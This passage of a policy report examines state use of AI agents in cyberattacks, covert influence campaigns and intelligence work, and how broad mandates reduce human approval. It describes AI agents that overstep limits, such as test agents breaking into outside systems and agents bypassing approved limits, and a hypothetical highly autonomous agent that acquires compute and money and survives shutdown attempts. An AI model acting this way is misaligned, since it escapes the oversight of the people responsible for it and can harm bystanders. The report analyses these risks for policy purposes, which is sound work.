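The clearest evidence of a plan to use agents for attack comes from the US Army. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to potential contractors. The command defends the Army's networks and hacks its adversaries. Its program, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, would create agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and able to find and "neutralize" targets. Until now, soldiers at computers have largely done this work.

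Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) gives further details from a question-and-answer document for contractors. The program is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralizing a target can mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it from the system. The software would move silently from device to device through a foreign network until it found its target, almost like a computer worm.

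ECHOTRIBBLE was still at an early stage when these documents came to light. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* that the Army had selected a bid. That would take the program beyond asking companies for ideas, but a working weapon would still be a long way off.

The documents don't make clear who would choose the targets. They call for agents capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets." This could mean that officers name a particular server and the agent locates it, which would be an approved plan, or that the agent decides what counts as a threat, which would be a mandate to attack. In either case, the agent would find its own way through a network, whereas Stuxnet's makers had fixed its behavior in advance. The agent would have to decide which machines to enter and what to do on each one, and some of them may belong to bystanders.

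Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such systems a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous." AI companies' own test agents broke into outside systems in 2026, which supports his warning. If the Army used ECHOTRIBBLE in a clandestine military operation, the secretary of defense could authorize the operation under section 394 without a presidential finding.

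The same command's Task Force Lexington is building agents for other purposes. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, its roughly ten members develop agents and train each one for a particular job in cyber operations. These jobs range from simple office tasks to hunting for intruders on the Pentagon's own network. This work is defensive, but an agent that learns to search a friendly network for intruders also learns skills that would be useful in a hostile one.

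In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, says of its agents: "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." He adds that his staff meet every day to decide which risks a human should answer for and which an agent can. His assurance describes current practice and leaves open whether agents will take on some of those decisions later. It also concerns who is responsible for a risk, and an officer could remain formally responsible for many steps that an agent takes without asking, as the brief approvals in the Claude campaign showed.

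### How close agents are to working alone

In the Claude campaign and the Taiwan intrusion, people built the system and gave it a goal. Researchers use the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) for a system that would need far less help. A HACCA could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It would be as capable as a sophisticated criminal group, and possibly an intelligence agency.

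Such an agent would need hacking skills and the ability to keep itself running, which includes finding computers to run on, paying for them and surviving attempts to shut it down. The known intrusions provide evidence of only some of these abilities.

| Ability | Evidence from the known intrusions |
|---|---|
| Attack well-defended networks in several stages | Partial. Claude got into a few high-value targets, with human approval between phases. The agents in Taiwan relied on familiar weaknesses. |
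| Set up and run its own infrastructure | None. People built the systems. |
| Coordinate many copies of itself | Good on a small scale. Up to eight agents worked in parallel in Taiwan. |
| Obtain computing power and money | None. |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | Weak. Anthropic noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts, and the Taiwan attackers' files ended up online. |
| Adapt and improve | Partial. The agents in Taiwan looked for new methods when blocked, but there is no sign that they improved their own underlying software. |

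The operations also fell well short of the standard of running unaided for months. The Taiwan attack lasted four days, and Claude could resume work across sessions spanning several days.

A state may not need its agents to have all of the missing abilities. An intelligence service can supply the servers, money and staff that a freestanding agent would have to find for itself. But anything it supplies could lead investigators back to it. A service that wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to leave more to the agent, even if its own staff could do the work better.

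Agents have improved quickly in tests, including Irregular's expert-level hacking challenges. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has estimated that AI's cyber capabilities double about every eight months. METR, an independent evaluator, earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months for software tasks. In early 2026, simply extending these trends suggested that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030.

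Progress has since been faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that the length of the mostly software tasks that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that success rate, public models can now complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If hacking ability improved at the same rate, a HACCA would arrive in roughly half the time the earlier estimate implied.

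Espionage may not follow that curve. A software task has a clear end point and nobody trying to stop the agent, whereas a spying agent has to stay unnoticed for months while defenders change passwords, repair weaknesses and investigate anything odd. There is much less public evidence about how well agents stay hidden than about how well they break in.

### What the public record cannot show

The known intrusions came to light because someone outside the operation could read its records. Anthropic ran the model that the 2025 group was using, Dream and Hunt.io found attackers' files online, and Trend Micro worked from leaked conversations. The public therefore hears mainly about attackers who used a company's service or were careless with their files. An intelligence service that ran a model on its own computers and deleted its files afterwards could avoid both kinds of exposure.

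This makes it hard to tell how much freedom states typically give their agents. A careful intelligence service might supervise them more closely than the known attackers did, because a single mistake could expose the operation, or less closely if it has better models and trusts them more. There is also no meaningful success rate. Anthropic could compare about 30 targets with a handful of break-ins because it saw the group's activity on its own platform, but outsiders rarely have a similar count for other operations.

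US contracting documents and conference speeches show only what the military wants to buy and what its leaders are willing to discuss. If the Army used an agent in a clandestine operation, the defense committees would learn of it through reports and briefings that the public would probably not see.

Ford responded to the claim that Taiwan had suffered the first AI-driven attack on a government by saying, "It's the first one we've heard about." Even a victim that discovers an intrusion may not realize that an agent carried it out. Hogue-Spears observes that the Taiwan attack would look like a routine security scan in ordinary logs, and that only the sequence of actions across several systems would set it apart. Agents may have carried out some of the intrusions that investigators have attributed to human hackers.

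## What can AI agents do in influence operations and intelligence work?

AI now does much of the writing, translating and profile-building in covert influence campaigns, and some states use it to sort intelligence in bulk. People still set a campaign's goals and do most of the work of getting its material to an audience. In most documented campaigns, operators used AI as a writing assistant, not as an agent running the operation. The clearest public example of an agent holding private conversations with unsuspecting people involves an exiled Iranian opposition group, not a state.

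### The tasks in an influence campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. The company linked four of them to state bodies or state media in Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The other five involved firms selling influence to clients, local political operators and an Iranian opposition group. Together with campaigns that OpenAI has exposed, these cases show fairly well which tasks software has taken over.

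| Task | What AI did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Studying an audience | Sorted voters by district and compiled profiles of politicians, journalists and activists | Chose the country and the groups to reach |
| Creating personas | Wrote biographies, generated faces and copied a real person's style | Decided whom to invent or impersonate, and obtained accounts |
| Writing | Most of the drafting, rewriting and translation | Supplied the topics and talking points |
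| Publishing | Scheduled posts and videos | Ran radio stations and front organizations, and dealt with editors |
| Replying | Wrote comments in batches and, in one case, chatted live | Usually decided where to comment |
| Measuring | Built dashboards of likes and views | Judged whether the campaign was working |
| Adjusting | Reworked material for different audiences | Changed the themes and the standing instructions |

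Writing is the most fully automated task. In Bangladesh, one person ran a program that prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Other software turned the results into videos and queued them for YouTube. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight, and found no evidence that a state directed it. The program repeated a fixed routine, whereas an agent with a mandate might choose a new audience or drop a story that was failing.

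The operation that Anthropic links to UAE officials came closer to a mandate, at least in writing. Its operator used a file of standing instructions to give Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions, to help "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally." But the operator still managed the work, which included about 300 fake influencer accounts, a front group that copied a real Swiss organization's identity, and speeches ghost-written for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. So a broad goal in an AI system's instructions is weak evidence that the system is choosing how to pursue it.

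Measuring the effect of an influence operation is harder to automate than it looks, because an agent told to increase likes and views could do so without reaching any voters. A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about a thousand fake accounts and a dashboard that counted the likes and views those accounts generated. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

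### The human work in recent state campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at international news sites, both of which depended heavily on people.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research body called the Social Research Center, apparently through a fake persona named Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the center recruited people in Latin America who seem to have done its research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians. The recruits apparently wrote much of what it published themselves. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, describes how the operators also impersonated officials and tricked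 schools into holding events they could use against Ukraine.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work, including drafting reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

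Some of the campaign's false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, which researchers commonly use to measure how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. That was the highest rating OpenAI had given any operation it disrupted. The denials are better evidence of reach than the operators' internal reports, since people writing to their bosses have reason to exaggerate. But a denial shows only that officials noticed a claim, not how many people believed it.

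The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though nobody knows how many of them read the articles. The same operators had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these spread less widely than the articles that real editors accepted, and drew few likes, views or replies.

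OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. In August, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described another Russian effort along similar lines, one that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

The Latin American campaign may share an organizer with one of Anthropic's cases. OpenAI found signs linking it to Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic ties the same organization to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. The operation still needed local staff because the station gave it an audience, and the same person used Claude to help manage them by writing their contracts,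 designing a scoring system for their articles and recommending whom to keep or fire.

China's campaigns can be even more labor-intensive. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was editing status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI called the effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). One report mentioned 300 operators in one province. ChatGPT refused the user's request for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

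### GoLaxy's plans and its results

The most detailed plan for automating a whole campaign comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson revealed the existence of its internal papers in August 2025 and later released an archive of them in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarizes the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab's analysis of the 399 pages.

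GoLaxy's "Intelligent Propaganda System" has four parts. The first monitors political news and the mood on social media, the second identifies people worth targeting, the third writes material for particular audiences, and the fourth posts, comments and reposts through hundreds of automated accounts. If all four worked together without supervision, the system would perform most of the tasks in the table above.

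The company's Taiwan database held about 23 million household registration records and detailed files on 170 politicians. A weekly report from late 2023, before Taiwan's presidential election, tracked 634,448 pieces of online content. The documents also include a US elections template covering more than 4,000 political figures and 5,000 journalists.

Other parts were plans. One project would sort people named in the Taiwanese news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group. Another would create at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English across ten scripted scenarios. Doublethink Lab could confidently identify only four social media accounts that GoLaxy operated.

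The documents include sales material, apparently written to impress the academy's leaders, so their performance claims warrant particular caution. Vanderbilt University (2025), where Goldstein and Benson work, says GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan. AI Incident Database (2025), which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes a more modest role, in which GoLaxy reportedly recommended messages that could weaken Taiwan's governing party before the election. The company lists a Chinese military psychological-operations unit and the government's Taiwan Affairs Office among its clients, but Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls GoLaxy.

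In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly within China. She finds that fully autonomous systems still seem to be largely in testing and that most products rely on human operators. GoLaxy struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. Western platforms look for accounts that act together, so the company had to make each persona behave like a separate person, which takes more effort per account. Ohlberg expects AI to help most with foreign languages, because Chinese firms have too few staff who can write convincingly for audiences abroad.

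### American interest in influence agents

In 2025, Biddle reported in The Intercept that US Special Operations Command, which oversees units that specialize in influencing foreign audiences, had included systems of AI agents on a technology wish list. The command wanted the agents to take specialized roles, increase the scale of its influence operations, and respond to online debates in real time. The list does not show that the command has used such a system.

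In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Yayboke argues that the United States should use agents to go on the offensive. Agents would map and monitor the websites and social media that matter in a target country, and suggest whom to address and when. They could also write the messages. Yayboke wants humans to check the sources and keep control at several points, and he opposes any domestic use. He is an executive at FilterLabs.AI, which may have a commercial interest in the idea.

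His proposal could fall under either step-by-step approval or an approved plan, depending on whether an officer sees each message. The command wants responses in real time, which would make an approved plan more likely. If an agent has to answer hundreds of strangers within minutes, officers can approve its instructions but can hardly approve every reply.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

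*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., Science, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. Its experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade participants in conversation, and the researchers compared the participants' views afterwards with those of control groups.

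Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short text by the same model. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers then found that extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. GoLaxy's sales pitch relies on detailed profiles, but given this result, its 23 million household records may be more useful for finding people than for changing their minds.

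The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their conversations. Researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. A government that trained an agent to persuade could therefore spread falsehoods that no official had chosen.

Chatbots have also shifted voters' views during real election campaigns. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. It moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

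In both studies, though, participants had agreed to discuss politics for several minutes as part of the research. A covert campaign has to find people who will do that with a stranger online, and keep them talking. The experiments measure how persuasive a model can be once it has someone's attention, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many minds a real campaign would change.

*Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., PNAS Nexus, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles with a political slant. It then published more and covered a wider range of subjects. Among survey participants shown articles from both periods, the later ones were as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

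This is strong evidence that AI can make propaganda cheaper without making it worse, but weaker evidence that AI alone caused the growth, because the site's managers could have changed other things at the same time. Survey participants were also given the articles to read, whereas a propaganda site normally has to reach readers itself.

### AI swarms and the limits of reach

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science*, that agents could overcome this problem. They define a swarm as many AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal, and adapt to how people respond. Older bot networks were easy to spot because they repeated the same messages. A swarm's members could each write differently, join separate communities, and slowly become familiar there.

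Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about false consensus. People often judge what is normal or true by what others around them seem to think. If several apparently unconnected members of an online group shared an opinion, the rest might move toward it without hearing a strong argument. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms of AI agents could flood the web with material that later AI models learn from.

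In a simulation at the University of Southern California, researchers gave a group of AI agents little more than an instruction to support a candidate, and the agents developed a coordinated strategy without a script, according to AI CERTs, a training company. The simulated audience also consisted of software, so the experiment shows that agents can coordinate but not whether people would believe them.

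Skeptics reply that campaigns have always had enough content and instead lack access to people who trust them. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that false stories are already plentiful, that most people see few of them, and that demand limits their audience. Making more or better ones should therefore change little.

Recent cases mostly support the skeptics. Anthropic found that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. A French company's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but hardly anyone responded. The operations with the widest genuine reach used state media that already had an audience. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality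 of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion.

However, Anthropic's evidence is biased because the company sees campaigns while their operators are producing material. It disrupted several before they could build an audience, and some of those might otherwise have grown.

The skeptics' reply is also stronger against mass-produced articles than against swarms, because a persona that spends months chatting about football or childcare before mentioning politics is trying to earn the trust that fake news sites lack. Operators have also started looking for other ways to overcome this lack of trust. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a real influencer to criticize the United States. The influencer already had followers, so the personas had to win over only one person. No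 public case yet shows a swarm building trust across a whole community, and GoLaxy's difficulty in creating accounts suggests that the obstacles are practical as well as technical.

### Sorting and monitoring intelligence

Intelligence services collect far more than their analysts can read, so sorting is an obvious task for AI. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a Chinese intelligence office dealing with religious affairs that once needed "many teams of analysts" and now runs as a single office with an AI assistant that produces thousands of investigations a month. Even 2,000 a month would be about 90 every working day, so unless the office is very large, its staff can give most of them only a quick look.

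Other Chinese officials used Claude to write daily intelligence reports and search surveillance databases. One security bureau produced its own manual on using AI. Officials also had Claude rate the political sensitivity of social media posts, then suggest people for "control", which could mean closer monitoring or coercive questioning. Even if an official made the final choice in each case, that official saw only the names Claude suggested, and nobody would have reviewed the people it passed over.

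In Mali, one consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers using mobile phone companies' data. When Anthropic banned the accounts it found, the Malian government ran the system on its own computers with other models. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI makes such surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

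Much of this is domestic surveillance, some of it routine in a police state. It is still relevant to covert operations abroad, because the same software could search a foreign ministry's stolen emails or track a government's critics in exile.

American agencies have announced less ambitious uses. Collins (2026), in *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*, reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a CIA-built system that processes and summarizes publicly available material. Osiris mainly advises analysts, which is the lowest of the four levels of delegation. In June 2025, the CIA's chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, told a conference that agents were the AI trend that most excited her, but FedScoop (2025) reported that she meant office tasks away from the "mission edge". She has also stressed that people must take on the risk and make the decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA’s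 Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*.

A year later, CIA Director John Ratcliffe was more impatient. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he said the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" and could not wait for a risk-free approach. He also said CIA officers would have to become as comfortable with code as with handling sources. He did not mention AI agents in his prepared remarks.

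Ratcliffe offered the reassurance that "only people can decide which path to follow," but his remarks do not show how much the CIA intends to delegate to agents. An officer who gives an agent a broad goal and leaves it alone for a month has decided on a path, just as one who approves each message has.

### Contact with possible sources

Recruiting a spy usually takes months of conversation. An officer has to learn what a person wants, judge whether they can be trusted and eventually ask them to take a serious risk. The think tank SCSP says AI agents could play a role in every phase of recruitment, but no intelligence service has publicly said that its AI agents talk to possible sources on their own.

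In the closest documented case, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political front used a shared AI agent to copy an activist's Telegram account. Anthropic reports that the agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know the account was AI-assisted. The network analyzed nearly 52,000 archived messages from the conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

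The agent kept up an impersonation, made contact and helped gather what an officer would want to know before going further, which are early steps in recruitment. Anthropic describes recruitment inside Iran as an aim of the operation but does not report that anyone agreed to work for the group. People remained closely involved through an approval committee and several layers of review, so the case does not show that an agent could manage a source alone.

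Russia's Social Research Center went further with recruitment, but relied on human operators. Its local employees worked for a foreign operation while believing they were helping a research platform. There is no evidence that an AI agent played Mia Clark, but one could have assigned and collected research from many more people at once. In a related development, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that Iranian hackers have used language models for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access.

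A state might accept an agent's clumsiness in a first approach, because most people ignore unexpected messages anyway. It would have less reason to accept clumsiness later. A person in Tehran who reveals a willingness to help a foreign power could face prison or death if the conversation were discovered. An officer who had met that person might also notice hesitation or fear that does not show in text.

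### Why mistakes are harder to correct

In the 2025 hacking campaign, Claude gave its operators stolen logins that did not work, which they could discover by trying them. Mistakes in influence work are seldom that easy to detect. A false claim may spread better than a true one, so an agent that measures its success by attention could count the mistake as a success. Similarly, in intelligence analysis, a software-generated profile that wrongly marks someone as a dissident may look just as convincing as an accurate one.

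An operator can close a stolen login or remove software from a network, although some damage may remain, but can't make people forget a message. In the Iranian opposition case, accounts impersonating real people sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Even if the operators had deleted it a minute later, some contacts might already have passed it on. Articles written with Claude for Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, also appeared on the news agency RIA Novosti and then on other pro-Kremlin sites, beyond the first publisher's control.

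Each copy can also lose the original's caveats. In one Russian state-media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anyone who later found the text, including an analyst or an AI system working for the same government, would not be able to tell from it that some claims had been marked unverified.

Automation can also expose an operation. In September 2025, the French company's supposedly independent sites revealed their connection by publishing almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A human editor might have spaced them out. For a state, such a mistake could reveal an entire set of false outlets.

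Material planted abroad can reach the sponsor's own public. Long before AI, newspapers picked up foreign stories without knowing who had placed them. Chatbots add another route because they search the web in many countries and languages. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organization, notes that language models sometimes link directly to sites and posts from foreign information operations.

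For *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) asked Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods the way an ordinary user might. They conducted the audit for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. In 15 percent of its answers, Claude repeated the false claim and cited Russian state-affiliated media. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4 percent of answers to similar questions. The audit covers Russian material reaching chatbot users, so it does not measure how often a government's propaganda comes back to its own citizens. But a chatbot that cannot recognize Russian propaganda might also fail to recognize an American fabrication.

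The US ban on covert action aimed at American politics or opinion depends on intent. In a human-run campaign, officials can at least ask the author of a story which readers it was meant for. An AI agent that writes thousands of versions for foreign audiences may post some where Americans are likely to see them, without any officer having considered who would read them.

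## How do broad mandates and AI agents reduce what humans approve?

Several years before AI agents could hack, presidents had begun to approve secret cyber operations in broader terms and leave the details to lower-level officials. A 2018 finding did this for CIA cyber operations, and a memorandum from the same year gave the military more freedom too. AI agents could take this further by making the choices that people at the lowest level still made. An official signing the same form as before could then be authorizing thousands of decisions that no person had considered.

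### Broader approvals before AI agents

In July 2020, Yahoo News revealed the CIA finding, citing former US officials. Chesney (2020), in *The CIA, Covert Action and Operations in Cyberspace*, describes it as a blanket authorization for cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and potentially others. Before the finding, the CIA needed approval for each operation from the National Security Council, the White House body where departments coordinate security policy.

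Earlier findings could also be broad. According to World Politics Review's *Don't Rush to Judge the CIA's Covert Cyber Offensive*, the council often writes findings around a broad objective, such as keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons, but has the White House approve specific operations. The 2018 finding instead authorized a kind of activity and removed much of the need for White House approval of specific operations.

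Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020), written by the Yahoo story's lead author, adds details. Under President Obama, officials had discussed some proposals for months or years. After the finding, a proposal could go "from idea to approval in weeks," and the CIA made many of the decisions itself. The finding also made it easier to attack financial institutions. It lowered the standard of evidence for acting against charities, media organizations and religious institutions that the CIA believed were secretly working for hostile intelligence services.

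The council's review was slow, but it let other departments object. Treasury officials had strongly opposed wiping or leaking banks' data, because foreign states might retaliate against American banks. If the CIA decides alone, someone still approves each operation, but no one involved in the approval is responsible for protecting the banks.

Chesney is fairly sympathetic to the finding. He argues that the long delays strongly suggest a change was needed, and notes that the Yahoo story identified no notable failures or abuses in more than a dozen operations. The lack of reported failures is only modest evidence that the CIA chose well, since failed or abusive operations might also have stayed secret.

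The military's version was National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It replaced an Obama-era directive that required several agencies to review proposed cyber operations, and it let the military approve many of them without the White House. According to Chesney, the administration thought too much screening had delayed some operations and prevented others.

The current rules may differ, but this is hard to check because NSPM-13 is classified and a revision could be too. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (December 2025) reported that the White House planned to re-examine NSPM-13. Its four unnamed sources cautioned that some of the plans might change.

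### The August 2026 memorandum on private companies

On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It orders the creation of a program in which vetted private US companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computer systems on the government's behalf. A director from the Department of Justice and another from the Department of Homeland Security run the program.

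On paper, the program is stricter than the 2018 finding. The directors must review "every cyber operations package" and approve it in writing before a company acts. They may not approve operations that result in "Critical Outcomes," meaning those likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by targeting a computer in the United States, must stop and immediately notify the program's managers.

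How much the directors decide depends on what a package contains, and the memorandum does not define the term. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expect a package to be a proposal that identifies targets and procedures. It could name one server, or it could name a criminal group and leave the company to find the group's servers. The second kind would be close to a mandate, although the directors would have reviewed and signed both.

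The ban on critical outcomes depends on a forecast, so an operation with a one in ten chance of killing someone arguably passes because a death is not "likely." Cooper and Chertoff also point out that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone above the directors could approve an operation that fails the test. If a company comes to believe an approved operation may have a critical outcome, it must report this immediately, but the memorandum does not require it to stop the operation while it waits for an answer.

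The directors can also approve an operation without settling whether a foreign state is involved. The program excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, but officials are to assume that a group is neither "unless clear intelligence exists" to the contrary. A gang that takes some orders from Russian intelligence and otherwise works for itself would be an eligible target. In CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Shah and Harding read the exclusion more broadly, as a ban on going after state-associated groups. They explain that officials might want such an assumption because working out a group's ties to a government can take months, and by then the chance to act may be gone.

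The program's annual report goes to two White House officials, and the memorandum does not mention Congress. CSIS recommends that the White House and congressional leaders agree on which committees are responsible for the program, because it could fail to fit clearly under any of the committees that cover homeland security, justice and intelligence.

The memorandum also doesn't mention AI, so it neither forbids companies from using agents nor sets conditions on their use. It directs the program's managers to use automation "wherever appropriate" and calls for standard templates for operations packages. A company's agent could therefore draft a proposal, and government software could check it, before either director reads it.

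The companies' legal risk may restrain them more than the memorandum does. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, explained on a panel described in IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions, with no discretion. But the reason to use an agent is that it can exercise discretion. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits would by definition be operating outside government supervision, and could expose the company to significant liability.

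This gives companies a good reason to give their agents narrow instructions. It may also give them a reason not to check closely what the agents have done, because the duty to stop and report begins only when a company discovers a breach. The government can also require companies to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they forfeit if they break their contracts.

The program's operating procedures, which were due on October 11, could close many of these gaps. Four days after that deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies. Parts of the procedures must follow a classified annex, so the public may never see the full rules.

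### Does the program need a finding?

The memorandum presents the companies' work as part of "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations" by federal law enforcement. That wording closely follows an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Cooper and Chertoff think the administration means to rely on that exemption, although no court has squarely decided whether it protects private companies working for the government.

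The same framing might also take the program outside the covert action statute, which excludes traditional law enforcement as well as intelligence collection. Nor is it obvious that disrupting a fraud ring is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. These arguments are probably enough to keep an ordinary operation against a ransomware gang outside the statute.

They are weaker when a group works partly for a foreign state. If officials approved an attack on such a group to weaken the state behind it, and meant to hide the US role, the operation would look much like covert action and would be hard to call *traditional* law enforcement. Cooper and Chertoff write that law enforcement agencies that disrupted criminal networks have usually had a court's authorization, worked with foreign partners, or both. A company that secretly destroyed servers in a country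 that had not agreed would not fit that pattern.

Calling the program law enforcement cannot settle whether the president must sign a finding, because a presidential memorandum cannot override a statute. In practice, though, the government's own lawyers will make the first and probably only decision. If they treat every operation as law enforcement, the president need not sign a finding, and the two directors can give final approval.

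### One approval can cover many more choices

Officials have always left choices to subordinates, but the number of staff limited how many choices a broad approval could cover. The CIA reportedly carried out more than a dozen operations in the first two years of the 2018 finding. Each needed staff to plan it and someone at the agency to approve it. If AI agents did most of that work, the same finding could cover hundreds of operations without being amended. The president must tell the intelligence committees about significant changes to a covert action, but it is unclear whether a large increase in the number of operations counts as one.

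The August program could grow in a similar way. Suppose the directors approve a package to disrupt a ransomware group's servers in three countries. A company with ten hackers would work through the servers over several weeks, and any of the hackers might notice that one server also hosted a school's website and ask a manager whether to go ahead. Under the same written approval, an agent might get through the list overnight and treat the loss of the school's website as acceptable, or not notice the website at all.

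### When review becomes a formality

One remedy is to make the agent stop and ask whenever a step needs human judgment. Whether people can keep up depends on how much activity there is, what share of it needs judgment, and how long each decision takes.

In an illustrative operation, an agent performs 10,000 actions in 30 days. If 2 percent of them need human judgment, an officer has 200 decisions to make. At 15 minutes each, these take 50 hours, about a third of one person's working month, so review on this scale is feasible.

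The table varies the numbers. Its last column shows how much time an officer could spend on each decision if the service still assigned only 50 hours.

| Actions in 30 days | Share needing judgment | Decisions | Time needed at 15 minutes each | Time per decision with only 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 50 hours | 15 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 250 hours | 3 minutes |
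| 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 500 hours | 90 seconds |
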